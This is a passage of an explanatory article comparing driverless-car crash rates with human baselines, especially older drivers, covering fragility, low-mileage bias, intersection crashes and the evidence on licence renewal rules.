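# Comparing AI risk with real human performance: older drivers, driverless cars and safety thresholds

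## What it means to judge a machine against human drivers

Anyone deciding whether an automated system is safe enough to use can compare it with a perfect system or with the people who now do the job. The second comparison needs a human baseline, the measured rate at which people doing the same task cause or suffer harm. This baseline matters because a machine that sometimes kills people may still be the safer choice if the drivers it replaces would have killed more. Driving has the best records for setting one. Police log crashes, researchers estimate how far people drive, and since 2020 the public in a growing number of US cities has been able to ride in driverless cars.

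*Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same cities. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state highway safety offices, responded in a July 2026 statement, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). He complained that Americans had demanded perfection of automated vehicles while "quietly accepting" over 36,000 deaths a year from human driving. His figure is consistent with *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), in which NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimated that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. Adkins argued that the right standard is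 "progress, not perfection", judged over millions of miles rather than by one viral video.

The complaint has some merit. Teoh and colleagues recall two crashes, one in 2018 when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and another when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Together, these crashes dented public confidence and shut down two driverless programmes. No single human crash has that effect on human driving. But "quietly accepting" is only half right. Goodall (2021) observed in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that governments could have required devices in new cars that cap speed or stop drunk people from driving but had not, yet police still enforce the laws against speeding and drunk driving. Adkins's comparison with seat belts and airbags is also loose, because those devices protect people in a car that a human still drives, whereas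 a driverless car takes over the driving and can fail in ways of its own.

SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), set out six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains the levels that matter most. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the human must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the human can stop supervising in certain conditions but must stay in the driver's seat and take over when asked. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving without supervision within its operating domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather that its maker designed it for or that regulators allow. A Level 4 vehicle with no human driver on board is a driverless car, and Waymo's taxis are the main example.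 Nobody has yet built a Level 5 vehicle, which would drive anywhere. Comparison with a human driver makes most sense for a driverless car, because a Level 2 car's crash record reflects both the person's driving and the machine's.

### Four yardsticks

The strictest standard for a driverless car is no harm at all. RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016) described people who feel that humans may make mistakes but machines may not, and replied that waiting for perfect cars keeps far-from-perfect humans driving in the meantime. Even a driverless car that never made an error would still crash, because people would drive into it. Blumenthal, in *approaches to assessing+communicating about AV safety*, rated absolute goals such as Vision Zero (the policy of aiming for no road deaths) as conceptually weak but functionally strong, and comparison with human drivers as the reverse.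 It is easy to check a safety record against zero, but comparing it with human drivers requires data that often does not exist.

The average-driver baseline is the crash rate of all human driving, including drunk, tired and distracted driving. RAND thought it sensible to let automated cars onto the roads once they were safer than that baseline. Goodall objected that a car that matched the average would be "somewhere between drunk and sober".

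The competent-driver baseline compares the machine with a sober, rested, attentive and careful person, using either that person's crash rate or what they would do in a given situation. Goodall estimated the rate from a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers and followed them for 30 million miles. All driving produced 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles, while driving free of the risk factors produced 1,347, a third fewer. Distraction accounted for nearly all of the difference and alcohol for very little, since the rate was 1,350 for attentive driving and 2,010 for sober driving. Those counts include many trivial bumps, though, and alcohol is a much larger factor in deaths. According to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), 38% of the drivers aged 16 to 59 who died in passenger vehicles that year had blood alcohol of 0.08% or more. How much safer the competent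 driver is than the average one therefore depends on which crashes are counted.

Waymo has aimed for a standard close to that of a competent driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejected the driving licence test as too low a bar and proposed a benchmark based on how a "nominal safe driver" behaves. Teoh and colleagues, who used the average-driver baseline, considered it legitimate to compare driverless cars either with how people drive on average or with how well a person could drive. They also cautioned that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

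The remaining comparison is with the driver the machine actually replaces. A driverless taxi in San Francisco takes much of its work from ride-hail drivers in slow, dense traffic, while the national average includes a great deal of driving in very different conditions. UMTRI's *groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan's transport research institute, describes a crash rate built from ride-hail drivers in the part of San Francisco where Cruise first planned to operate. The researchers could not take the figure from national files, which leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police. Even this baseline is only approximate, since the person replaced changes from trip to trip and may be a drinker who would otherwise have driven home, a retired teacher who has not had a crash in forty years, or someone who would have caught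 the bus. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) discusses people who would otherwise use public transport, citing the transport analyst Todd Litman's figure that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport riders. On that figure, a car much safer than the average driver could still be more dangerous than the bus.

The same machine can pass by one of these yardsticks and fail by another. Take Goodall's two rates, and imagine a machine that crashes 1,700 times per 100 million miles. Suppose that it will replace a fleet of professional drivers who crash 1,500 times over the same distance. (The 1,700 and the 1,500 are invented.)

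| Yardstick | Crashes per 100 million miles | Machine at 1,700 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No harm at all | 0 | Fails |
| Competent driver | 1,347 | Fails |
| Driver actually replaced | 1,500 | Fails |
| Average driver | 2,020 | Passes |

The machine's owner could truthfully advertise 320 fewer crashes per 100 million miles than the average for human drivers. A city that replaced the professional fleet with the machine would have 200 more crashes over the same distance. If the machine instead replaced people driving home late from bars, who crash, say, 2,500 times per 100 million miles, the city would have 800 fewer.

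### How crash rates work

The usual measure is the crash involvement rate, which is the number of crashes in which a driver or vehicle took part, whoever was at fault, divided by miles driven. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash counts towards the Waymo's rate, although another car started it. Counting this way means researchers don't have to decide who was to blame in thousands of crashes, and human drivers' records also include many crashes that someone else started.

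A comparison also requires counting the same kind of event on both sides. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) gives 314 crashes per 100 million miles for US drivers in their forties, less than a sixth of Goodall's figure for all driving. Most of the difference arises because the foundation used crashes that police had recorded, while the sensors in the volunteers' cars also picked up low-speed knocks that did no damage.

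The miles in the denominator measure exposure, the amount of activity that creates the chance of harm, but some miles are more dangerous than others. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the state's safest road, a toll motorway, and its most dangerous class of road. They imagine comparing a new automated car, equipped with modern safety features and driving empty city streets in fair weather, to an average human in a twelve-year-old car who also drives in snow, at twilight and on bad rural roads. The automated car would look safer even if it drove no better than the human. A fair comparison matches at least the roads, and if possible the weather and the vehicles.

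A rate can also fall while total harm rises. If driverless taxis had half the crash rate of the cars they replaced but travelled more than twice as far, there would be more crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of a lower injury rate. Streetsblog reported that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars.

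Dividing one group's rate by another's gives a rate ratio, where 1 means no difference. Waymo's 68% reduction is a rate ratio of 0.32. Because crashes are rare, chance can noticeably change the ratio, so researchers attach a confidence interval, a range of values that are plausible given the data. If they repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. The interval around Waymo's 0.32 runs from 0.25 to 0.40, well below 1. For crashes with cyclists, Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo cases. They calculated a ratio of 1.19, slightly worse than human drivers, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could be much better than people around bicycles or more than three times as bad.

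Researchers can divide by licensed drivers or by population instead of miles, and the choice can reverse a ranking. In 2024, 12.6 of every 100,000 Americans aged 75 to 79 were drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 15.1 for those aged 40 to 44 (calculated from tables in IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*). Per mile, the older group had the higher rate in 2022, with 2.8 involvements per 100 million miles against 1.6 for the younger group. The rankings differ because the older group drives much less. The per-person rate shows how much of the country's road harm involves a group, while the per-mile rate shows how risky a given trip is. A licensing office has good reason to look at the rate per licensed driver, because it decides who can drive but not how much they drive. The National Safety Council's *Age of Driver* reports that the overall crash rate per licensed driver falls steadily with age,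 although the fatal crash rate rises again from 75.

Per-mile figures can also be misleading for people who drive little. Cox notes in *Older drivers* that low-mileage drivers of any age do much of their driving on city streets, while high-mileage drivers do more of theirs on freeways, where crashes per mile are much rarer. This low-mileage bias may make older drivers look somewhat worse than they are. Miles are still the only sensible unit for a driverless taxi, because the car holds no licence and may work most of the day.

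### Risk to oneself and risk to others

A crash rate does not show who got hurt. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety counted drivers' deaths separately from the deaths of people outside their vehicles. Drivers aged 80 and over died at more than six times the rate per mile of drivers aged 30 to 49, but they were involved in the deaths of others only about 22% more often than drivers aged 30 to 59, and less often than drivers under 30. Much of the difference is due to fragility, meaning that older people are more likely to be killed or badly hurt in a crash of a given force.

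Fatal crash rates depend on how frail people are as well as how they drive, which complicates the human baseline. If a frail driver dies in a collision that a younger one would have walked away from, the death raises the rate even though the driving was no worse. Carrying mostly 85-year-olds would raise a driverless taxi's rate in the same way. A driverless car also has no driver to endanger, so the risk falls on any passengers and on the people around it, who did not choose to ride in it. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall doubted that the public would accept it, even though it would save 900 lives overall.

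### Why older drivers are a useful test

Older drivers make a good test because governments already have to decide how much risk to allow from them. Researchers have measured that risk for decades, by age and by type of victim. The group is also large, with about 35 million licensed drivers aged 70 and over in the United States in 2023, according to Cox. Most US states have special renewal rules for older drivers, but the rules start at different ages because there is no agreed point at which the risk becomes too high.

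Rules for older drivers are still changing, and in different directions. Illinois changed its renewal requirements for older drivers on 1 July 2026 (Wells, 2026, *Road Safety and Fairness Act Changes Senior Driver Renewal Rules*). In Britain, the College of Optometrists responded in November to news of a government plan for compulsory eye tests (*College and AOP welcome Government's intention to introduce mandatory sight tests*, 2026). Jervis (2026) described the plan as applying to drivers over 70 (*Over-70s face mandatory eye tests if they want to keep on driving*). New Zealand is dropping cognitive tests for older drivers, to some approval (Otago Daily Times, *Scrapping cognitive tests for older drivers welcomed*).

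The comparison between older drivers and driverless cars has limits. A person who loses a licence may lose the means of getting to a doctor or a friend. Keeping a driverless car off the road does the machine no harm, although its would-be passengers may lose out. People in an age group also vary widely, and most will never hurt anyone, whereas a fleet of driverless cars is closer to one driver copied many times. Ageing does not impair all of a city's drivers at once, but Koopman and Widen point out that a single faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it.

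A licensing office with an 82-year-old applicant and a regulator with a driverless fleet both have to decide how safe is safe enough. They also have to decide who it must be safe enough for, the person who chose to get into the car or the cyclist in the next lane.

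## What crash records show about older drivers

Per mile driven, American drivers aged 85 and over are involved in more fatal crashes than any other age group, including teenagers. The rates below are for 2022 and come from IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Older people* (2026). IIHS divided the number of drivers in fatal crashes in each age group by the miles that group drove, as estimated by a national travel survey. The rate ratios use IIHS's unrounded counts and mileages.

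| Driver age | Fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles | Rate ratio, compared with ages 50–54 | Rate ratio, compared with ages 35–54 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16–19 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 50–54 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 70–74 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 75–79 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 80–84 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 85 and over | 7.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |

Drivers aged 50 to 54 had the lowest rate of any age group, so older drivers look worst when compared with them. That low rate seems partly due to chance. The rate is 1.6 at ages 40–44, 2.2 at 45–49 and 1.4 at 50–54, and people surely do not become much worse drivers in their late forties and then recover. Error in the mileage estimates is a more likely cause, since the survey covers only a sample of residents. The 35–54 age range, which IIHS often uses as its middle-aged group, gives a steadier comparison. Against that group, the excess at 70–74 nearly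 disappears, and the ratio for the oldest drivers drops from 5.5 to 4.2.

Older drivers stand out much less when nonfatal crashes are also counted. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's figures for 2014–2015, drivers in their 70s had 301 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the 314 for drivers in their 40s. Drivers aged 80 and over had 432, which is 38% more than drivers in their 40s but fewer than drivers aged 25 to 29 (526) or 20 to 24 (572). For fatal crashes alone, the rate for drivers aged 80 and over was 3.4 times the rate for drivers in their 40s. Both comparisons use the same mileage, so an error in the mileage cannot explain why the ratio is 1.4 for all crashes and 3.4 for fatal ones, and the older drivers' crashes must be more likely to be fatal.

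### Fragility

The main reason is fragility. Li, Braver and Chen (2003), in *Fragility versus excessive crash involvement as determinants of high death rates*, worked out how much of older drivers' death rate came from fragile bodies and how much from extra crashes. They used US records for 1993–1997 and started from an identity:

driver deaths per mile = driver deaths per crash × crashes per mile

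The study used deaths per crash as a marker of fragility. Among men aged 80 and over, 9.28 drivers died for every 1,000 who crashed, and 1,126 crashed per 100 million miles, which gives 10.45 deaths per 100 million miles. Among men aged 30 to 59, 2.16 drivers died for every 1,000 who crashed, and 374 crashed per 100 million miles, which gives 0.81 deaths per 100 million miles. The older men had 4.3 times as many deaths per crash and 3.0 times as many crashes per mile, so their death rate per mile was 13 times as high.

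Because the two ratios multiply, Li and colleagues compared their logarithms, which add. The logarithm of 4.3 is 1.46 and that of 3.0 is 1.10, so fragility's share is 1.46 out of 2.56, or 57%. This is a share of the logarithm, not the amount by which the death rate would fall without the extra fragility. If those men had survived crashes as well as middle-aged men did, their death rate would have fallen by about three-quarters, to three times the middle-aged rate. It would have remained higher because they crashed more.

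Fragility mattered even more among men aged 70 to 74. They died 2.2 times as often per mile as middle-aged men but crashed only 1.1 times as often, so Li and colleagues attributed 87% of the excess to fragility. Teenage boys died about four times as often per mile as middle-aged men because they crashed 4.4 times as often. They were slightly less likely to die in any given crash.

Deaths per crash is an imperfect measure of frailty, since it also depends on speed, seat belts and the car. Men died more often per crash than women at every age, and because men's bodies are no more fragile, Li and colleagues suspected that speeding, drinking and unworn belts were the reason. Older drivers wear belts more, drive more slowly and drink less, so deaths per crash probably understates their fragility. However, their cars may make them look more fragile than they are. IIHS's *'Retirement vehicles' raise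 the risk of crash fatalities for older drivers* reports that many people keep one last car for the rest of their driving years, and drivers aged 75 and over were less likely than middle-aged drivers to have a car with good crash-test ratings.

Police records inflate the crash rate of older drivers, because a minor collision that leaves a 40-year-old unhurt may go unreported, while the same collision breaks an 82-year-old's rib and is reported. The records may also contain a clerical error. *Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths in Relation to Driver Age* (Tefft, 2012) left out 1997 because that year's national crash file listed 85,657 drivers as exactly 90 years old, against 52,709 in the study's other fifteen years combined. Li and colleagues had used the same series through 1997. If their copy contained the error, about a tenth of the crashes they counted for drivers aged 80 and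 over did not involve drivers that old, and fragility's share should be somewhat larger.

Cicchino (2015), in *Why have fatality rates among older drivers declined?*, applied the same method to later years and found that fragility explained a larger share of older drivers' excess death rate. By 2005–2008 it accounted for 77% of the excess at ages 75 to 79 and 68% at 80 and over, according to IIHS's *Decline in crash risk spurs better outlook for older drivers* (2015). Fragility's share grew because older drivers' crash rates had fallen faster than their risk of dying in a crash, not because older people had become frailer. Cox reports similar results for 2016–2023.

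### Who dies

Most of the people killed in crashes involving older drivers are the older drivers themselves, which fits the idea that fragility is the main reason for their high fatal crash rate. In 2024, 5,322 people died in US crashes involving at least one driver aged 70 or over. According to IIHS, 57% of them were the older drivers, 13% were their passengers and 30% were other people. In crashes involving a driver under 30, the young drivers made up 37% of the dead, their passengers 17% and other people 46%. In crashes involving a driver aged 30 to 69, other people made up 43%.

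Of the 1,582 other people who died in the older drivers' crashes, 964 were vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and others not enclosed in a vehicle) and 618 were in other passenger vehicles.

These shares can mislead, because when more drivers die because they are frail, everyone else's share of the deaths shrinks even if the number of other people killed stays the same. Deaths per mile avoid this problem. The table shows some of Tefft's rates for May 2008 to April 2009.

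| Driver age | Driver's own death, per 100 million miles | Deaths outside the driver's vehicle, per 100 million miles | Deaths outside the driver's vehicle, per 10,000 drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16–17 | 2.68 | 2.59 | 1.06 |
| 20–24 | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| 30–39 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 50–59 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 70–74 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 80–84 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 85 and over | 5.46 | 1.19 | 0.42 |

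Per mile, drivers aged 85 and over were ten times as likely to die as drivers in their 50s, but only twice as likely to be in a crash that killed someone outside their vehicle. Drivers aged 20 to 24 were more dangerous per mile to people outside their vehicle than drivers aged 85 and over were. Per driver, the oldest group had the lowest rate of such crashes of any age group, because they drove so little.

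Older drivers' passengers fare much worse than people outside the car. Tefft reports 1.17 passenger deaths per 100 million miles for drivers aged 85 and over, nine times the rate for drivers in their 50s. These passengers are typically old too, so they are as fragile as the driver.

Estimates of the excess risk to outsiders depend on the mileage data used. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's 2014–2015 figures, drivers aged 80 and over pose a 22% higher risk to outsiders than drivers aged 30 to 59. In Tefft's 2008–2009 tables, the difference is about 50%. The two studies took their mileage from different surveys, and the Foundation warns against comparing them closely.

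Japanese data come closer than these US counts to measuring blame, because police there decide who was mainly responsible for each crash. Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara (2024), in *Revisiting Older Drivers' Risks of At-fault Motor Vehicle Collisions in Japan*, analysed nearly 1.9 million at-fault crashes from 2016 to 2020. Men aged 85 and over caused 661 crashes a year per 100,000 licensed drivers. The rate was 497 for men in their early 50s, 1,034 for men aged 20 to 24 and 1,811 for men aged 18 and 19. Women's rates were lower but rose more steeply with age, from 264 in their late 50s to 571 at 85 and over. Women aged 20 to 24 had about the same rate as those aged 85 and over.

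Older drivers hit more cyclists and pedestrians than younger adults did. Men aged 75 to 79 caused 71 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 licensed drivers a year, compared with 47 for men in their early 30s. Ichikawa and colleagues suggest that slower perception of hazards may be part of the reason, since many Japanese residential streets are narrow and have no separate pavement. On average, crashes caused by older drivers did not injure more people outside the car than crashes caused by other drivers. In crashes caused by men aged 85 and over, 67% of those killed were the drivers themselves and 11% were pedestrians, compared with 31% and 38% for male drivers of all ages.

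Ichikawa and colleagues concluded that older drivers do not pose a high risk to others, and that the results were mostly consistent for men and women. Their tables support this less well for women. Dividing the deaths outside the at-fault driver's car by the number of licensed drivers gives these annual rates:

| At-fault driver | Deaths of others per 100,000 licensed drivers, ages 45–54 | Ages 80 and over |
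| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Women | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Both | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Older men killed fewer other people than middle-aged men, while older women killed nearly three times as many as middle-aged women. The figure for older women rests on only 52 deaths in five years, so the rate is imprecise, but chance can't explain so large a gap. Middle-aged Japanese women are exceptionally safe drivers by this measure, and women of 80 and over only reach the rate of men their own age. The data don't include mileage, and because older people drive less, their risk per mile would look worse than this. However, Ichikawa and colleagues report that their earlier study, which used distance, found generally the same pattern by age. Japanese police also count only deaths within 24 hours of a crash.

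### Low-mileage bias

Rates per mile can also be distorted by low-mileage bias. People who drive little do a larger share of their driving on busy streets, where there are more crashes per mile, so a group of them can look dangerous even if nobody in it drives badly.

Suppose that everyone has 550 crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets and 200 on freeways. These rates are made up, but the researcher Mary Janke reported the ratio between them, 2.75, in 1991. If 10,000 local drivers each cover 4,000 miles a year, all on streets, they drive 40 million miles in total and have 220 crashes, a rate of 550 per 100 million miles.

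Suppose 10,000 commuters each drive the same 4,000 miles on streets and another 8,000 on freeways. They have the same 220 street crashes, plus 160 on freeways, for a total of 380 crashes in 120 million miles, or about 317 per 100 million miles. The commuters have more crashes, but their rate per mile is much lower because freeway driving adds many miles and relatively few crashes.

Finally, suppose that three-quarters of middle-aged drivers are commuters and three-quarters of older drivers are local drivers.

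| Group of 10,000 drivers | Million miles | Crashes | Crashes per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commuters | 120 | 380 | 317 |
| Local drivers | 40 | 220 | 550 |
| Middle-aged group | 100 | 340 | 340 |
| Older group | 60 | 260 | 433 |

In this example, everyone drives equally well on a given road, and the older group has fewer crashes in total but a 27% higher crash rate per mile. Real older drivers also have fewer crashes when they drive less. In *Baseline Driving Mileage Predicts State-Reported Crashes Across 5 Years*, Tian, Freed and Ross (2019) followed 519 healthy Americans aged 65 to 90 and found that those with high annual mileage had more at-fault crashes than those with low mileage.

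Researchers have tested the idea by comparing older and younger people who drive similar distances. *A Re-assessment of Older Drivers as a Road Safety Risk* (Langford, Koppel and colleagues, 2006) describes a small Finnish study in which the age difference disappeared once the groups were matched on mileage. In a Dutch survey of 47,502 drivers, most people aged 75 and over were safer than younger drivers who drove the same distance. Risk rose with age only among low-mileage drivers, who made up just over a tenth of the older group, and the rise was not statistically significant.

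Langford and colleagues then studied about 900 drivers in Wellington, New Zealand, nearly all aged 80 or over. Those who drove 20 km a week or less reported 568 crashes per 10 million km, and those who drove 200 km or more reported 61. Age cannot explain this ninefold gap, since everyone was about the same age, and road type can explain at most part of it. If streets are 2.75 times as dangerous as freeways, someone who drove only on streets would have 2.75 times the crash rate of someone who used only freeways.

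Langford and colleagues suggested another explanation, that people drive less when their eyesight or thinking is failing. Their high crash rate per mile would then partly reflect worse driving. The cause matters to a licensing office, since someone who crashes more because of busy streets may still be a good driver.

The mileage may also be wrong. *Older driver estimates of driving exposure compared to in-vehicle data* checked the self-reports of 159 Canadian drivers aged 70 and over against a logging device in their cars, and found that 45% chose the wrong distance category. Those who wrongly chose the lowest category had all driven further than they thought, and those who wrongly chose the high categories had all driven less. Such errors raise the crash rate per distance driven for apparent low-mileage drivers and lower it for apparent high-mileage ones, so they would exaggerate the gap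 that the New Zealand study found. In that study, 11.8% of the people who drove least had crashed in the past two years, compared with 15.9% of those who drove most. Nearly all of the ninefold difference in crash rates therefore came from the distances, which the drivers had estimated themselves.

Staplin, Gish and Joyce made this objection in 2008. According to a summary on the website Visual Expert, Langford's group responded with more objective measures and softened its conclusions, but still found that low-mileage bias greatly exaggerates older drivers' risk. The street-and-freeway explanation may also not hold outside cities. *Are rural older drivers subject to low‐mileage bias?* used GPS travel diaries from 60 rural drivers and found that those who were older and those who drove less each did a smaller share of their driving on urban streets.

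Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, tried to correct national death rates for the bias. They replaced miles with an index equal to a driver's minutes per mile multiplied by their trips per year. Short, slow trips, which suggest street driving, raise the index. Men aged 70 and over had 1.73 times the fatal crash risk of men in their 60s when measured by miles, but 1.09 times when measured by the index. For women, the ratio fell from 2.08 to 1.22.

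This correction is probably too strong. If two people make the same number of trips and spend the same time driving, the one who covers half the distance counts as having twice the exposure. The result also fits badly with the evidence on fragility, which Rolison and Moutari did not separate out. In Li and colleagues' data, men aged 70 and over who crashed were 1.9 times as likely to die as men in their 60s who crashed. If that still held, a ratio of 1.09 for deaths would mean that the older men, including those in their late 80s, crashed over 40% less often as a group than men in their 60s under the same conditions, which is hard to believe.

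Low-mileage bias is real, but nobody has measured its size well. It could plausibly account for much of the 38% excess in all crashes among drivers aged 80 and over, since road type alone produced a 27% excess in the invented example. It cannot explain why their crashes are so much deadlier.

### Intersections

According to IIHS, multiple-vehicle crashes at intersections made up 43% of fatal crash involvements for drivers aged 80 and over in 2024, compared with about 24% for drivers aged 20 to 64. The share rises steadily with age from the late 60s. Some of the rise reflects older drivers' smaller share of other crashes, such as running off the road alone.

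Intersections are particularly difficult for older drivers. Cox reports that failing to give way is the most common error among older drivers who crash. In a national study of serious crashes, the most frequent error by drivers aged 70 and over was inadequate surveillance, which includes failing to look and looking without seeing. They were also more likely than middle-aged drivers to misjudge a gap in traffic or another vehicle's speed. In the United States, drivers turning left across oncoming traffic have to give way, watch for other vehicles, and judge gaps and speeds all at once. Alcohol is less often a factor for older drivers than for younger ones. Of the drivers aged 70 and over who died in 2024, 10% had blood alcohol of 0.08% or more, about a quarter of the share among drivers aged 16 to 59.

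Fragility also adds to older drivers' deaths at intersections, where cars often hit each other side-on and a car's side gives little protection. Li and colleagues found that drivers aged 75 and over died in side impacts 13 times as often per mile as drivers aged 30 to 59. They had such crashes 2.7 times as often and were 4.9 times as likely to die in one, so an older driver may die after misjudging a left turn when a younger one would have only bruises. In frontal crashes, the older group's death rate was about seven times as high.

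### The long decline

Older people's driving has become much safer since the 1990s, despite fears that an ageing population would cause many more crashes. *Continued trends in older driver crash involvement rates in the United States* (Cox and Cicchino, 2021) found that fatal crash involvements per licensed driver fell by 43% between 1997 and 2018 for drivers aged 70 and over, and by 21% for drivers aged 35 to 54. By 2017, police records showed people in their 70s crashing less often per mile than the middle-aged, which had not happened before, though their fatal crash rate per mile was still higher.

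Better health probably helped by delaying failing eyesight and cognitive decline. Safer cars helped people survive. Cox cites an estimate that side airbags protecting the head and torso cut front-seat deaths in impacts on the occupant's side by 45% for people aged 70 and over, and by 30% for those aged 13 to 49. IIHS's *Crash rates for drivers in their 70s drop below those of middle-aged* (2020) also mentions clearer road signs, roundabouts and possibly changes to licence rules.

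Part of the fall in crashes per mile may be low-mileage bias in reverse. Between the mid-1990s and 2008, average annual mileage rose by 60% among drivers aged 75 to 79 and by 51% among those aged 80 and over, according to IIHS. If many of the extra miles were on freeways, the crash rate per mile would have fallen even if nobody drove better. Extra driving cannot explain the fall in fatal crashes per licensed driver, because it would have pushed that rate up.

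Crash deaths among people aged 70 and over, including pedestrians and passengers, fell from 25.9 per 100,000 in 1975 to 14.4 in 2009, then only to 13.6 by 2024. The number of deaths in 2024, 5,679, was still 50% higher than in 1975 because there were many more older people.

Fatal crash involvements per older licensed driver also levelled off, and IIHS reports that virtually all of the 43% fall came in the first half of the period. Over the following decade middle-aged drivers got worse, probably because speeding and drink-driving increase when the economy grows. With middle-aged drivers as the human baseline, older drivers would have improved against it in those years partly because middle-aged drivers had become more dangerous.

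## What licence rules for older drivers have achieved

In a 2021 count cited by NHTSA, 20 US states shortened the time between licence renewals for older drivers, 19 required more frequent vision tests, 17 barred renewal by post or online, and only Illinois required a road test. No state set up its rules as an experiment, so researchers have to compare places or periods with different rules.

Researchers can measure the effect of a licence rule better by following each state before and after it changes the rule than by comparing states that have the rule with states that don't, because states also differ in their roads, weather and policing. They can use middle-aged drivers in the same state as a control. A recession or a new speed limit affects drivers of all ages, but making older people renew in person should have little effect on the crashes of 45-year-olds. Dividing the change among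 older drivers by the change among middle-aged drivers removes much of the effect of events that affect both groups.

Tefft's 2014 study of 46 states used this method. After a state began requiring in-person renewal, the fatal crash rate of drivers aged 85 and over was 0.72 times what it would otherwise have been. Tefft's results imply that the corresponding ratio for drivers aged 40 to 54 was about 1.04. Dividing 0.72 by 1.04 to adjust for the change in the younger group gives 0.69, which raises the estimated reduction from 28% to 31%.

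Most of these studies divide crashes by the number of people of a given age, because states lack good historical records of how many older people held licences or how far they drove. A rule that leads people to give up driving therefore lowers the rate even if the remaining drivers drive no better.

### In-person renewal and vision tests

In-person renewal has the best evidence of any rule. In 11 years of data from all US states, Grabowski, Campbell and Morrisey (2004) found 17% fewer daytime deaths among drivers aged 85 and over in states that required in-person renewal. They found no effect at younger ages. Vision and road tests brought no further gain, according to Siren and Haustein's review *Driving licences and medical screening in old age* (2015).

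Tefft published two versions of his analysis, with different figures. The AAA Foundation's *Driver License Renewal Policies and Fatal Crash Involvement Rates of Older Drivers* (2014) reports that in-person renewal reduced fatal crash involvement by 25% among drivers aged 85 and over, and by 9% among all drivers aged 55 and over. The journal article reports the 31% reduction at 85 and over, and no statistically significant effect in any younger group.

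The comparison with middle-aged drivers accounts for the change from 28% to 31%. The rest of the gap probably comes from other changes to the model and from the years covered, since the report starts in 1985 and the article in 1986. The article also uses five-year age groups instead of the report's ten-year ones, and smaller groups make a modest effect harder to detect. The article's 95% interval for the reduction at 85 and over is wide, from 3% to 52%, so the two versions don't really conflict. Grabowski and colleagues studied many of the same deaths, so their results aren't fully independent confirmation.

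The two versions also seem to disagree about vision tests. The report found no significant change in fatal crashes when states added or dropped them. The article separated tests taken at a compulsory visit to the licensing office from tests required of people who could otherwise renew by post or online. Tests at a compulsory visit added nothing to the effect of the visit. Where there was no compulsory visit, a vision test was associated with a rate ratio of 0.64 for drivers aged 85 and over (interval 0.49 to 0.85). A compulsory visit or a vision test alone seems to work about as well as both together, so meeting a clerk or an optician may matter more than the test itself.

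In 2004 Florida began requiring a vision test from drivers aged 80 and over, including those renewing by post or online. McGwin and colleagues (2008) found that deaths among drivers of that age fell by 17%, while Automotive Fleet reports that death rates in neighbouring Alabama and Georgia did not change.

Since 2011, Utah has required drivers aged 65 and over to take a vision test at each licence renewal. *Mandatory Vision Test for Driver License Renewal in Association With Traffic Fatality* (Pan, Evans and colleagues, 2023) found no fall in deaths or injuries relative to people aged 45 to 64. Utah's rule starts 20 years before the age at which Tefft found an effect, so a benefit confined to the very old could easily have disappeared in the average.

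There is no good evidence that road tests for older drivers improve safety, though nobody has been able to study them well. Only three states in Tefft's data required the tests, and they rarely changed their rules. Illinois changed its rules around 1990, when it dropped the test for drivers aged 69 to 74 and made drivers aged 81 and over renew their licences more often. A 1998 study by Rock, cited by Siren and Haustein, found that crashes did not rise in the younger group or fall in the older one.

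### What happened when states relaxed their rules

Hamann, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite change, looser renewal rules, in *Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement*. They collected police records on 19 million drivers aged 40 and over who crashed in 13 states between 2000 and 2019. Seven of the states changed how often drivers had to renew or appear in person, and all seven loosened their requirements.

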